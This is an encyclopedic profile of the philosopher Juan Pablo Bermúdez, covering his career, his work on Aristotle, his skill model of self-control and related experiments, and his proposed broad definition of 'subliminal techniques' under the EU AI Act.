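# Juan Pablo Bermúdez: his career and his work on self-control, AI influence and human autonomy

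## Training, posts and collaborators

Juan Pablo Bermúdez (full surname Bermúdez Rey) is a Colombian philosopher and cognitive scientist, and a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Southampton in England. He works on the philosophy of action and the ethics of artificial intelligence. On his staff page, *Dr Juan-Pablo Bermúdez*, he describes his subject as a single issue, control, and asks three questions about it: how people control their actions, what limits that control has, and what the ethical and political consequences are when people with limited control encounter particular social conditions and new technologies. He is a different person from José Luis Bermúdez, another philosopher of mind who has written about self-control.

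Self-control here means the ability to keep to one's commitments despite a conflicting desire or a lack of motivation. In *The skill of self-control* (2021), Bermúdez concentrates on cases where a commitment, such as an intention or a judgment about what would be best, conflicts with a temptation, such as a craving, an emotion or an urge. For example, someone who has decided to save for a house might notice an expensive wine on sale. In *Temptation and Apathy* (2024), he adds cases where nothing tempts the person but they lack the motivation to act.

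Autonomy is the ability to decide and act on values that are one's own. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) sets out two requirements for it. The person's values and beliefs must really be theirs, and the person must be able to guide their actions by them. Self-control helps only with the second requirement. The paper cites failures of self-control, along with slips of habit and planning errors, as evidence that people's power to guide their actions is fragile. A man indoctrinated by a cult may have enough self-control to keep strictly to its diet and still have little autonomy, because the values he acts on are not his own.

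### Degrees and posts

Bermúdez studied philosophy throughout, earning his first degree and master's at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia and then a PhD at the University of Toronto. *Juan Pablo Bermúdez Rey*, a Universidad Externado de Colombia staff profile apparently from February 2024, lists the degrees in that order. The University of Pittsburgh's *Juan Pablo Bermúdez* (2019) dates the PhD to 2016, but neither source dates the other two degrees.

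His first posts were in Bogotá. He held a research fellowship at the Universidad de los Andes on a project called Getting Better at Simple Things, with money from the John Templeton Foundation, a private American research funder. The Pittsburgh page places the fellowship before 2019, without exact dates. He was also teaching at Externado by 2016, since a paper he published that year lists both Externado and Toronto as his affiliations. By 2019 he was an assistant professor at Externado and a member of its Social Neuroscience research group. He kept a position there through most of the moves that followed.

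In the autumn term of 2019 he was a visiting fellow at Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science. He planned to examine the scientific study of self-control using conceptual analysis and experimental philosophy, which tests how people use a concept by asking them about specific cases. He then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Neuchâtel, in Switzerland. In January 2021 he gave Neuchâtel and Externado as his affiliations on the final draft of *The skill of self-control*.

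After working in philosophy departments, he moved from Neuchâtel to the Dyson School of Design Engineering at Imperial College London. He was a research associate there in September 2023, according to the author note on *The AI Act needs a practical definition of ‘subliminal techniques’* (Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues, 2023), an opinion piece for the news site Euractiv. Huawei Technologies, the Chinese electronics company, funded the research paper behind that piece.

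By early 2024 he had left Imperial. The Externado profile describes him as a researcher and teacher at Externado, a postdoctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, and an associate of the Institute for Ethics in Technology at Hamburg University of Technology. The institute's staff page, *Core Team*, still lists him as an associate and gives Southampton and Externado as his employers.

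Southampton lists his current grade as Lecturer B but gives no start date. He probably started in 2024. The profile from early that year does not mention Southampton, and the university's repository added a record of the 2023 paper by Bermúdez and colleagues on 3 December 2024. None of his co-authors on that paper gave a Southampton affiliation, so the most likely reason for the record is that he had joined the staff. He appears to still be there, as PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, places him in Southampton and lists publications of his from 2026.

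### Who sets the goals of action?

Bermúdez worked on ancient philosophy before he wrote at any length about self-control or AI, and his papers on Aristotle already address the problem of control. In *Practical Reason, Habit, and Care in Aristotle*, Bermúdez (2016) begins with the limits of animals' control. Animals move toward what appears pleasant and away from what appears painful. They control these movements in the sense that the movements start from their own perception and desire. But they don't control what appears pleasant to them, because nature largely determines that, so they don't control their goals. This raises the question of whether humans control theirs.

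Interpreters of Aristotle disagree about whether he thought people set their goals by reasoning. Intellectualists, among them Terence Irwin and John McDowell, hold that he did. Anti-intellectualists, of whom Jessica Moss is the most prominent recent example, hold that he thought people get their goals from their character and use reason only to work out how to reach them.

Aristotle's words favour the second camp. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he remarks that a doctor does not investigate whether to heal, only whether to prescribe walks. Elsewhere he writes that deliberation concerns "the things toward the goals", never the goals. On this view, practical reasoning needs a goal to begin and so cannot produce it, roughly as geometry needs its axioms.

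Intellectualists can answer these passages in two ways. They can say that character supplies only an abstract goal, such as "the noble", and that reason must specify what would count as noble in each case. Or they can say that reason coordinates goals by checking each one against the person's wider concerns and rejecting those that do not fit. Bermúdez replies that specifying and coordinating are both forms of deliberation, and that Aristotle has already said deliberation does not extend to goals. He says he is keeping this part of his case brief. An intellectualist could fairly answer that deciding what nobility requires in a given situation is setting a goal, just a more specific one.

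His better evidence is a debate in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. An unnamed opponent argues that everyone pursues what appears good to them, that what appears good depends on the sort of person one is, and that nobody chooses to be that sort of person. It would follow that nobody is bad voluntarily. Aristotle replies that each person is in a sense the cause of their own character, and therefore in a sense of how the good appears to them. An intellectualist's obvious reply would be that reason can decide what appears good or what sort of person to become, but Aristotle says neither, and he uses no word for reason in his reply.

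Aristotle says that people cause their own character by habituation, which means doing the same kind of thing again and again. Bermúdez thinks that this repetition is enough to produce a thoughtful adult, though many scholars have found it too mechanical and have added some teaching of concepts. On his account, people enjoy what comes naturally to them, but only until their capacity gives out. Eating is pleasant until one is full, and walking until one is tired. Repetition raises that limit. A runner in training can go further before the running starts to hurt, and someone who practises a demanding intellectual activity can stay with it, and enjoy it, for longer. Habit therefore extends pleasures that people already have, but it cannot create a taste for something wholly against their nature.

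This idea is attractive, but its textual support is weaker than it looks. The main supporting passage comes from the *Problems*, a compilation that most scholars attribute to Aristotle's school rather than to Aristotle himself.

The notion of care gives reason a role again. Aristotle's example is the athlete, who knows that practice builds abilities and therefore chooses what to practise. Choosing the exercises, fitting them together over months and keeping the competition in view all take reasoning. So reason can shape a person's goals indirectly, by directing the habits that form their character, which in turn determines what appears good to them. Bermúdez calls this position "indirect intellectualism". On this view, human action forms a loop in which actions build character, character shapes desire, and desire leads to further actions, whereas animal action runs straight from natural disposition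 to movement. He defends a middle way between the two camps again in *Can reason establish the goals of action?* (2017).

The weak point of the account is how the loop starts. Aristotle's opponent raises this by objecting that a careless person may just be the sort of person who does not take care. Aristotle answers that such people became careless by living carelessly. Bermúdez admits that an appeal to care can look like begging the question, and he relies on the example of the athlete to defend it. But the athlete already wants to win, so the example shows that someone with a goal can train for it, not how a person with a bad upbringing would come to want a better character. Bermúdez accepts part of this. He treats control over one's actions as an achievement that not every human being has, and he grants that a person's first sense of what is good comes from whoever raised them.

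He concludes that individuals control their own goals only because they were first shaped by other people's reason. He adds that, for Aristotle, this care is mainly a task for political institutions, but he leaves the defence of that claim to another essay. He also leaves open how such dependence on others is compatible with autonomy. A version of this problem arises in the later work on AI. If other people's influence makes a person capable of self-government, then influence as such cannot be the threat to autonomy, and one has to say which kinds of influence are.

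### Collaborators

Bermúdez wrote the Aristotle papers and *The skill of self-control* alone. He wrote most of his experimental work and most of his work on AI with co-authors. His first regular co-author was Alejandro Rosas, with whom he wrote about moral judgment, the human capacity to share intentions, and what ordinary people count as weakness of will.

Bermúdez has worked on self-control and effort mainly with Olivier Massin, Samuel Murray and Chandra Sripada. Massin is a philosopher who has tried to define effort, and the two wrote a survey article, *Efforts and their feelings* (2022). Murray, who works between philosophy and psychology, joined Bermúdez in two studies of how people use the everyday concept of self-control. Sripada holds a joint appointment in psychiatry and philosophy at the University of Michigan. In *The skill of self-control*, Bermúdez argues that Sripada's theory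 does not explain how a person guides an act of self-control while it is going on. A year later, they and others published an experimental paper on willpower.

Sripada also co-leads Self-Control in Context, the Templeton-funded project on poverty and self-control that Bermúdez leads from Externado. The project's staff page, the Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Our team*, lists the psychologist William Jiménez-Leal as lead analyst, and Santiago Amaya and the Toronto psychologist Michael Inzlicht among the scientific advisors. Sripada and these three wrote a methods paper with Bermúdez and two of the project's research assistants, *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab* (2026), which PhilPeople lists among Southampton's recent publications. The paper is a tutorial on using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to sort written material such as survey answers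 into categories. It does not discuss the ethics of AI.

Bermúdez's ethical work began with the group at Imperial, where Rafael Calvo holds a chair in engineering design and Sebastian Deterding a chair in design engineering. His other main collaborator, Rune Nyrup, was an associate professor at Aarhus University in Denmark by September 2023. Bermúdez wrote the Euractiv piece with Calvo, Deterding and Nyrup, and three more Imperial researchers, Laura Moradbakhti, Céline Mougenot and Fangzhou You, joined them for the paper on subliminal techniques. According to that paper's statement of contributions, Bermúdez and Nyrup, both philosophers, led the thinking, research and drafting, while Calvo and Deterding helped develop the ideas, edited and supervised.

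Bermúdez has also been linked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a University of Cambridge institute that studies the effects of AI. His profiles at Externado, Southampton and Hamburg list no post there. The 2023 paper shows no Cambridge connection either. Six of its seven authors gave Imperial as their address, and Nyrup signed as an independent researcher. There is a loose tie through Emily Elstub, a doctoral student who, like Bermúdez, is an associate of the Hamburg institute and who is also a student fellow at the Leverhulme Centre.

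His most recent collaborators on AI are Stefan Buijsman and Sarah Carter. PhilPeople credits the three with *Autonomy by Design* (2025), which discusses AI systems that support human decisions. Carter works on the ethics of digital technology. Buijsman finished a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics at Stockholm when he was 20 and later turned to the philosophy of AI at TU Delft, as he recounts in *Stefan Buijsman*, a profile on the website of 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities. He also co-founded the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, which turns ethical values into design requirements that engineers and regulators can use.

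## How people control their actions: skill, habit, effort and willpower

A person can sincerely decide to eat better and still not know what to do when a colleague offers them cake. In *The skill of self-control*, Bermúdez calls this the guidance problem, the question of how a general intention becomes the detailed, well-timed control that a situation requires. His answer is the skill model, which holds that people control themselves much as they drive a car.

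### The skill model

His main example is Tom, who has agreed with his husband, Tim, to save all they can for a house. While shopping for groceries, Tom sees a rare Burgundy on sale. He imagines opening the door of his new home, but he still wants the bottle. He turns away and looks at his shopping list, but there is wine all around him. Finally he phones Tim, and it works when Tim sternly reminds him that they have enough wine already. Tom intended to save money the whole time, but he had to notice when one method was failing and find another.

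The choice of method can make a big difference. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children of four and five could eat one treat immediately or wait, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, and get two. Children told to think about how chewy and sweet the marshmallow was waited less than five minutes on average. Those who thought of it as a fluffy cloud waited 13 minutes, and those who imagined it was only a picture waited 17.

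According to Chandra Sripada's theory, when the brain detects a conflict between a temptation and a commitment, it estimates the benefits and drawbacks of each available method of self-control and selects the best one, without the person being aware of it. Bermúdez accepts that such calculations play a part, but he thinks the theory leaves out the person's role. He compares it to a fully autonomous car, whose passenger chooses the destination and presses a button but has no control over how the car brakes or deals with pedestrians. If self-control worked only like this, Tom would have started the process without guiding it.

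Bermúdez fills this gap with ideas from research on bodily skills, which divides control into levels. The top level is a general intention, such as Tom's intention to save. At the next level down, the person works out how to act on that intention in the current situation. This reasoning is conscious but faster than ordinary deliberation, because it uses images and feelings as well as statements. For example, someone deciding where to put a sofa can picture it in different parts of the room without measuring anything. The reasoning produces a more specific intention, partly made up of images or feelings, which automatic processes can then carry out. These processes direct attention, hold back movements and monitor how well the method is working.

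Information also flows back up. The monitoring is mostly unconscious, but the person feels some of its results. The most useful of these feelings for self-control is mental effort, which indicates how demanding a method is and is likely to become.

In Tom's case, the model works roughly like this. His intention to save leads him to ask how he can do that in front of this bottle. He decides to picture his new front door, and his attention shifts to the picture. As his desire grows, keeping the picture in mind takes more effort, and feeling this effort prompts him to look for an alternative. He goes through the same steps with the shopping list before he tries the phone. Tom makes each change himself, for a reason and in response to something he can feel. This is why Bermúdez thinks self-control is an intentional action and not just something that happens to people who have formed the right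 intention.

He supports the model with research on how people form intentions. People who make a specific plan for when, where and how they will act are better at sticking to exercise, giving up smoking and improving their diet. People who see a goal as something they want to do, rather than have to do, report less temptation and persist for longer. These findings fit the model, but they do not directly support its most distinctive claim, that people reason in the middle of a temptation. A specific plan might help because it leaves the person less to work out later. The closest evidence comes from the marshmallow studies, where children who tried more methods, and more varied ones, tended to wait longer.

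Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith object to the idea that self-control is an intentional action at all. If Tom wants the wine more than anything else at that moment, it is hard to see what could motivate him to act against that desire. The skill model explains how Tom guides his efforts, but not why he makes them when his strongest desire is for the wine.

The model implies that the better people become at resisting temptation, the less often they do it, so Bermúdez calls self-control "self-effacing". After a few struggles in the wine section, for example, Tom will know that it is risky for him, so he can avoid it or promise Tim in advance that he won't buy anything. This takes less effort than resisting the wine when he sees it. Bermúdez cites studies in which people who reached their long-term goals did not resist temptation more often than others but felt it less often. However, these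 are correlations, and they would also appear if some people had weaker temptations to begin with. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether practice makes the difference.

The model relies heavily on the feeling of effort, so it matters what kind of feeling it is. Bermúdez and Massin's 2022 survey separates theories of effort from theories of the feeling of effort, since a task that someone wants to do can feel easier even when it takes just as much effort. In *What Is the Feeling of Effort About?* (2025), Bermúdez defends what he calls the single-feeling view, which holds that people have the same feeling of effort when they concentrate as when they lift something heavy. Other researchers had studied the feelings of mental and bodily effort separately. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the feeling helps people sense how hard an action is, control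 its intensity and decide whether to continue.

### Habit and automatic action

The skill model leaves a lot to automatic processes, so it needs an account of how people can control automatic actions. Bermúdez had discussed this in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?* (2017). Some philosophers explain an expert's control by what the expert thinks and believes during the performance. Others hold that practised, automatic processes are enough.

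His later work draws on both views. Experts leave many details to automatic routines, but they also need a particular kind of attention and can choke if they lose it. How much they need to think depends on how hard the task is. An experienced driver can leave most of a familiar route to routine, but has to think much more in an unfamiliar city in heavy rain.

Habits seem harder to control than skills. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) reject a view associated with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, on which habits come from mindless drill and each habitual action is a copy of earlier ones. They point out that "automatic" can mean unintended, uncontrolled, inflexible or triggered by a stimulus, and that an action can have some of these features without the others. Someone who picks up a coffee cup out of habit still adjusts their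 grip to the cup. Habits can also serve new goals, as when a driver uses driving habits to reach a restaurant for the first time.

People who act out of habit are less obviously acting for reasons. Actions are usually explained by what the person believed and wanted, but an explanation by habit ("he carried straight on out of habit") mentions neither. Bermúdez and Felletti discuss two responses to this problem. Peter Railton argues that training and upbringing give people quick feelings about a situation that reflect reasons they never spell out. For example, someone about to tell a story may sense that the topic is making the listeners uncomfortable, and stop. Santiago Amaya argues that a habit can link an intention to the usual way of carrying it out, as when someone who wants breakfast has their usual cereal. If the habit has served them well, that gives them some reason to rely on it.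 On either account, people can act for reasons without deliberating first.

Habits can also go wrong, because people usually pay little attention while following them. For example, a group of Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba marched away from their plane in perfect formation. Bermúdez and Felletti think that slips like this are intentional actions, since a habit guides them. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that people act intentionally only if they know what they are doing as they do it, but the soldiers thought they were hiding who they were. Bermúdez and Felletti treat this as a problem for Anscombe's view. But her followers could accept that the soldiers didn't march intentionally, which seems reasonable for a slip.

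Bermúdez set aside conflicts between commitments and habits in the 2021 paper on skill. He returns to them in *Is intending just remembering?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Wayne Wu. Wu argues that intention is a form of practical memory that resembles working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. For example, someone searching for a red object keeps red in mind and watches for it. On Wu's account, acting on an intention takes vigilance and sustained attention.

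Bermúdez replies that it also takes "strategic management", which means adjusting how much influence the intention has compared with competing forces such as habit and emotion. Someone about to give a speech may have the plan clearly in mind and still need to calm their nerves. Wu could answer that people resist these forces by keeping their attention on the goal. Tom's case suggests that this isn't always enough, since thinking about his new home was the first thing he tried.

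### What counts as self-control?

Much of Bermúdez's experimental work is about what ordinary people mean by self-control. The John Templeton Foundation's review of the science of self-control (2020) described deep disagreements among researchers about how to define and measure it. *Believe in Your Self-Control*, a 2024 review by Bermúdez and others, surveys evidence that people's beliefs about how self-control works affect how it works for them.

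*What's inside is all that counts?* (Bermúdez, Murray and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the disagreement with two friends who are equally successful at giving up smoking. One throws out her cigarettes and agrees to pay her colleagues $2,000 if they catch her smoking. The other keeps a pack in her desk and relies on willpower. On a "results view", both have exercised self-control, because both have kept their commitment. On a "process view", only the second has, because self-control requires a particular kind of mental process.

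The researchers ran two studies with 296 participants in total. In the first, 147 people read about five students who were tempted to go out the night before a test. They rated each student from 0 to 100 on effort, impulse control, resistance to temptation, willpower and self-control, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

| What the student did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thought about the drawbacks of going out | 90.7 |
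| Resisted the urge by effort | 90.4 |
| Put on headphones and a study playlist | 76.6 |
| Used an app that blocked her phone | 75.8 |
| Gave in and went out | 16.1 |

In the second study, 149 people suggested ways for characters to keep their commitments in three situations. One character was afraid of heights and had to attend a dinner in a high-rise building, another was a doctor who felt sick while operating, and the third was trying to join a criminal gang whose boss had frightening dogs. Participants suggested 919 methods that used only the character's own mind and 344 that used something in the surroundings. They also recommended the mental methods about twice as often, although they thought these took more effort. They rated the mental methods as slightly more effective, but the difference may be due to chance.

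Bermúdez and colleagues conclude that people accept both kinds of method as self-control but see the purely mental kind as more typical. The first study supports this better than the second, because every character in the second was already in the difficult situation. A doctor in the middle of an operation can't do much to change her surroundings, and the gap between the two kinds of method was widest for her. The researchers acknowledge that this timing may have affected the suggestions.

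*Will-powered* (2022), by Bermúdez, Sripada and others, challenges the idea that people count planning as self-control at all. It points out that people often need willpower to carry out a plan for avoiding temptation. A smoker who has decided to throw out her cigarettes, for example, may have to do it while she wants one. People who credit her with self-control may be responding to that moment of willpower and not to the plan. The experiments separate the two, and the paper concludes that resisting a present temptation is, as its subtitle puts it, the "difference maker" for self-control.

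This makes the earlier ratings harder to interpret. The student with the blocking app was already tempted to go out when she switched it on, so her rating of 75.8 may partly reflect the willpower she needed to do that. The two papers therefore don't show whether people would see self-control in someone who avoided a temptation by planning alone.

Planning may be a better method than willpower, whether or not people call it self-control. Bermúdez and colleagues cite studies in which changes to people's surroundings, or support from others, helped students do better and smokers quit, though they note that purely mental methods sometimes work just as well. In the paper on skill, Bermúdez says that his argument doesn't depend on whether planning counts as self-control, and that readers can call it "self-regulation" if they prefer. That seems right for the theory, but people who think only willpower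 is real self-control may overlook methods that would help them more.

Moral judgments also affect which self-control methods people recommend. *Moralization and self-control strategy selection* (Murray, Bermúdez and De Brigard, 2023) reports three experiments with 317 participants, who read about people tempted to break a commitment. The participants chose whether to advise these people to focus on the commitment and the reasons for it or to find a distraction from the temptation.

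In the first experiment, 29 participants recommended focusing in 77% of the cases with a morally good commitment, such as volunteering at a homeless shelter, and in 42% of the cases with an immoral one, such as continuing an affair. In the second, which had 60 participants and also measured their self-control, the figures were 72% and 52%. However, the temptations also differed. The volunteer was tempted to stay in bed, while the person having the affair felt guilty and was tempted to end it, so participants may have been responding to the difference between laziness and guilt.

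The third experiment mostly avoids this problem. It left out the immoral commitments, and its 228 participants rated how morally good each remaining commitment was. The higher their rating, the more likely they were to recommend focusing. Participants' belief that people with good commitments were acting on their own values accounted for about 31% of this effect. Murray and colleagues note that participants had only two options and were advising someone else, so the results may not reflect what people do when they are tempted themselves.

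### Temptation and apathy

All of this work assumes that self-control means overcoming something that pulls a person away from a commitment. Bermúdez, Berthelette and colleagues argue in *Temptation and Apathy* that this is only half of self-control. People with good self-control tend to be healthier and wealthier, yet recent studies suggest that effortfully resisting temptation makes no difference to whether people reach their long-term goals. Bermúdez and his colleagues think this puzzle arises because researchers have defined self-control too narrowly.

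They define two problems. In temptation, a person most wants to do something that they believe would go against a commitment they have. In apathy, a person believes that their commitment requires some action, but their motivation is too weak to get them to do it, and would be too weak even if nothing else attracted them. Their example is Sanjay, who has promised himself that he will exercise today. He isn't tired and there is nothing good on television, but he doesn't feel motivated to start. If he exercises anyway, he has used self-control without overcoming a temptation. And if he did want to watch television, switching it off would not be enough to get him moving.

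An obvious objection is that Sanjay is tempted to skip his exercise. The paper answers by comparing him with Annemarie, who has decided to walk across a glass bridge but becomes frightened as she approaches it. Her fear makes her reconsider her decision, so she stays where she is. Sanjay also stays where he is, but he doesn't reconsider whether to exercise. He keeps wondering whether to go for a run or to the gym, and whether to start now or in five minutes.

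The contrast is convincing for these two cases, but it may be hard to apply in practice. Someone who keeps putting off choosing an exercise may also be looking for an excuse not to do any. The authors accept that many people who stay on the sofa are giving in to a weak temptation, and that an observer could not tell them apart from people like Sanjay.

If the distinction is sound, the two problems call for different remedies. Someone facing a temptation can often remove its source, for example by putting the cake out of sight. Apathy has no such source, so the person more often has to change how they think about the task, perhaps by treating a musician's dull exercises as a game. In the paper's small study, 25 people each gave five ways of dealing with each of four problems, two of each kind. For apathy, they mostly proposed changes in thinking. For temptation, they leaned towards changing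 the situation, but this difference was not statistically significant. The tests also treated each person's 20 answers as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests.

Apathy also creates a difficulty for the skill model. The paper still describes self-control as a skill, but the feeling of effort may be a poor guide for someone like Sanjay. Apathetic people are oversensitive to the drawbacks of acting, so the feeling that leads Tom to change his method might just lead Sanjay to give up.

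### Poverty and social media

The downsides of self-control may also differ from person to person. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a study in which children from poorer families who had more self-control behaved better but aged faster biologically. His project Self-Control in Context, funded by a $300,000 Templeton grant, investigates how poverty hinders people's long-term goals. It repeatedly asks participants about their experiences during their daily lives, which should avoid a weakness of the experiments above, in which people judged imaginary characters. Bermúdez's publications on PhilPeople so far include the team's tutorial on text analysis but no findings on poverty.

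Bermúdez's interest in how circumstances affect self-control goes back at least to *Social media and self-control* (2016), a book chapter that is also his earliest listed work on technology. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that self-control helps people shape their lives, and through this their identities, and that it depends closely on their ability to direct their attention. Social media could therefore weaken self-control if they make people easier to distract. He treats this as an open question. It is hard to settle because people who are already easily distracted may also spend the most time on social media.

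## Defining "subliminal techniques" for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and bans a few uses. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, banned harmful "subliminal techniques" in Article 5(1)(a), but neither the draft nor earlier EU law defined the term. By November 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had its own version. It banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting" someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Companies that broke the rule would face fines of up to €30 million or 6% of their worldwide turnover.

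Many ethicists and legal scholars feared that courts would read "subliminal techniques" too narrowly to protect anyone, while companies feared that courts would read it too broadly. Most commentators wanted to change the text, but Bermúdez and colleagues kept the wording and looked for its best interpretation. They wrote their 2023 paper for designers who want to act ethically, and they don't promise that following its advice would satisfy the law.

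### The Narrow Definition

Psychologists usually call a stimulus subliminal if it affects people who don't notice it. The paper explains this with two thresholds. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is loud, bright or long enough to change what a person does, and the subjective threshold when the person is aware of having perceived it. Subliminal stimuli pass only the objective threshold. Researchers identify them by asking participants whether they noticed anything and comparing their behaviour with that of people who weren't exposed. On the Narrow Definition, a subliminal technique influences behaviour through such a stimulus.

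Such techniques can be useful. In one experiment, researchers sent faint vibrations through car seats and seatbelts to tell drivers about their energy use. The drivers seemed to drive more economically, even those who said they hadn't felt anything. In its briefings on the draft, the Commission imagined a more worrying case, in which an inaudible sound in a truck's cab keeps the driver at the wheel for longer than is safe.

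Bermúdez and colleagues agree that the law should cover the truck example, but think it should cover much more. They base their legal argument on Recital 16 in the draft's preamble, which mentions stimuli that people cannot perceive and then "other subliminal techniques" that impair people's autonomy in ways they are unaware of or "even if aware not able to control or resist". The word "other" implies that imperceptible stimuli are only one kind of subliminal technique. Recitals are not binding, but judges use them to interpret unclear provisions.

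Researchers agree that subliminal stimuli have much weaker effects than popular accounts suggest, which weakens the scientific case for the Narrow Definition. The effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and the stimuli seem able to trigger only actions that a person already intends. Sensitivity also varies between people, and with tiredness and attention, so one driver might hear a sound that another misses.

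The Center for Data Innovation (2022), a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, used similar evidence to question the ban itself. It added that the EU had already prohibited subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising and regulated "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead or pressure users. This is a reasonable objection to a special law against flashed images, but a weaker one against a ban on everything Recital 16 describes. Rules for advertisers and online platforms would also not obviously apply in the truck's cab.

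The most important argument is the ethical one, that the Narrow Definition leaves out most of the practices people worry about. In one experiment, make-up adverts matched to Facebook users' predicted personalities led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, although critics have questioned the method. In another, reordering the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and many participants didn't notice.

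Uber, the taxi app, has sent its drivers messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". The target was arbitrary, but it made stopping work feel like a loss. Both this message and the sound in the hypothetical truck could keep a tired person driving. Only the sound would count as subliminal under the Narrow Definition, because the Uber driver can read the message.

### Where influence threatens autonomy

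To explain what these cases have in common, the paper builds a model of autonomous action from its two requirements for autonomy, which are authentic values and the ability to guide one's actions by them. In this model, people's values and beliefs shape their decisions, which lead to actions. Guidance means noticing when an action departs from those values and correcting it.

Outside influence can affect this process at three points. It can distort how people form values and beliefs, as a biased search ranking might. It can distort a decision, as Uber's message might. Or it can act directly on behaviour, as a device connected to the brain might if it made someone do something they hadn't chosen.

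Awareness matters at all three points because people cannot try to correct something they haven't noticed. Bermúdez and colleagues grant that awareness is often not enough, since people canCknowingly give in to temptation. But they argue that because people already have limited control over their values and actions, anyone who influences others should avoid weakening that control further, and that people should have the chance to find out that someone is influencing them, how the influence works and how it affects them.

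The model also helps explain which kinds of influence threaten autonomy if everyone depends on other people to form their character, a question Bermúdez's work on Aristotle left open. Parents shape their children's habits in ways the children don't understand, but on this model that is not a distortion if it leaves the children better able to form and act on their own values. If so, a lack of awareness is a warning sign, and the harm to autonomy is the loss of that ability.

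### The Broad Definition in use

The authors set four requirements for a definition. It should fit the legal text, cover all or most of the cases that motivated the ban, avoid excessive burdens on companies and give designers practical guidance. Their Broad Definition counts a technique as subliminal if it aims to influence people who are likely to be unaware of at least one of the following:

- the attempt to influence them
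- how the influence works
- its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and beliefs

For example, someone may recognise an advert, and even admit that it worked on them, without knowing that an algorithm chose it to suit their personality. The authors interpret the words "even if aware" in the recital as describing cases like this, where the person is aware of the attempt but not of the method or the effects.

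But this interpretation leaves out people who fully understand how they are being influenced and still can't resist. A gambler, for example, may know exactly how a betting app keeps them playing. The recital seems to cover this case but the Broad Definition doesn't, so in this respect the definition is narrower than the text it is meant to explain.

The paper turns the definition into a series of checks for designers. The first is whether the system influences people's decisions in predictable ways. Uber's message clearly does, because it was written to keep drivers working.

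They then check for each kind of unawareness. Drivers will almost certainly notice the message, though some may take it for neutral information. Fewer will realise that the target is arbitrary, or that people work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A driver who accepts another trip may also think that the message did not influence the decision. One kind of unawareness is enough, so the message probably counts as subliminal. However, the same technique might fool a new driver but not an experienced one, and the authors acknowledge that researchers still need to develop ways of measuring unawareness.

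Next, designers ask whether the technique significantly reduces people's capacity for authenticity or guidance. Suppose a driver had planned to stop at ten because she was tired, but each new target leads her to make one more trip. She has lost some of her ability to act on her own plan. Another driver may simply be glad to know he is close to $40. Designers would need evidence about how drivers usually respond, and they would have to decide how much impairment is significant, since the paper gives no threshold.

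If the technique does distort behaviour, designers assess the risk of harm to the driver and others affected, such as passengers. If it doesn't, they keep monitoring the system, because its effects may change. For example, Uber's software might learn which target keeps each driver driving. The paper leaves the details of risk assessment and monitoring to future work.

### Does it cover almost everything?

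Few people know how any recommender system works. If not knowing how an influence works is enough to make it subliminal, every film suggestion and search result might count. The authors reply that many AI systems, such as those that compress video or run industrial machinery, don't influence people's decisions in the relevant way. That is true, but the objection is about systems that do influence decisions, such as recommender systems.

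They also point out that a technique is a method that produces its results predictably, so occasional confusion among users doesn't count. They use this to exclude many systems for translation, face recognition and credit approval, because users are not predictably unaware of how these systems influence them. This is hard to believe of credit approval, since most applicants have little idea how a lender's model reached its decision. They accept that a system does count if it personalises its messages or tests different versions to find the most persuasive, and many commercial websites do both.

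The definition would be more plausible if "how the influence works" referred only to how a message affects the person, not to the software behind it. If someone knows that a bookshop recommends what similar customers bought, they understand the influence fairly well without understanding the algorithm. Uber's drivers may lack even this basic understanding. But the paper doesn't specify how much a person needs to know.

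The last reply is the most successful. The draft banned only subliminal techniques that materially distorted behaviour and were likely to cause harm. In EU consumer law, material distortion means impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Bermúdez and colleagues extend this to autonomous decisions in general. On their definition, a technique materially distorts behaviour when it significantly impairs the abilities needed for authenticity and guidance. An ordinary film suggestion does not significantly impair those abilities, so the ban would not cover it.

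This reply limits the ban without narrowing the definition. A company would still have to check most of its consumer products to see whether they distort behaviour, using concepts that are hard to measure. The reply also fits poorly with the paper's ethical claim that people should always have the chance to understand how others are influencing them, because it lets companies use as many subliminal techniques as they like if they avoid harmful distortion. That may be a fair reading of the law, but it requires less of designers than the model of autonomy does.

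Huawei funded the work, and the ban would also apply to any AI systems it sold in the EU. The requirement to avoid excessive burdens and the last reply both suit such a funder, but the definition itself doesn't, because a company that wanted the lightest possible rule would have preferred the Narrow Definition.

### Other definitions

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopted the Broad Definition of subliminal techniques and proposed definitions of the two new terms. They defined a system as manipulative if it has an incentive to change people, behaves as if it intended to, and does so covertly, and as deceptive if it intentionally creates a false impression, for example of its goals or abilities. They also wanted the Act to protect people's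 preferences, because a system could change what people like long before this affects their behaviour. They recognised that manipulation is not always hidden, since people often know when someone is trying to make them feel guilty.

*Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, also recommended the Broad Definition, though it didn't represent the OECD's position. The paper by Bermúdez and colleagues seems to have attracted modest academic interest. An undated university record shows that it had three citations in Scopus, a database of research publications.

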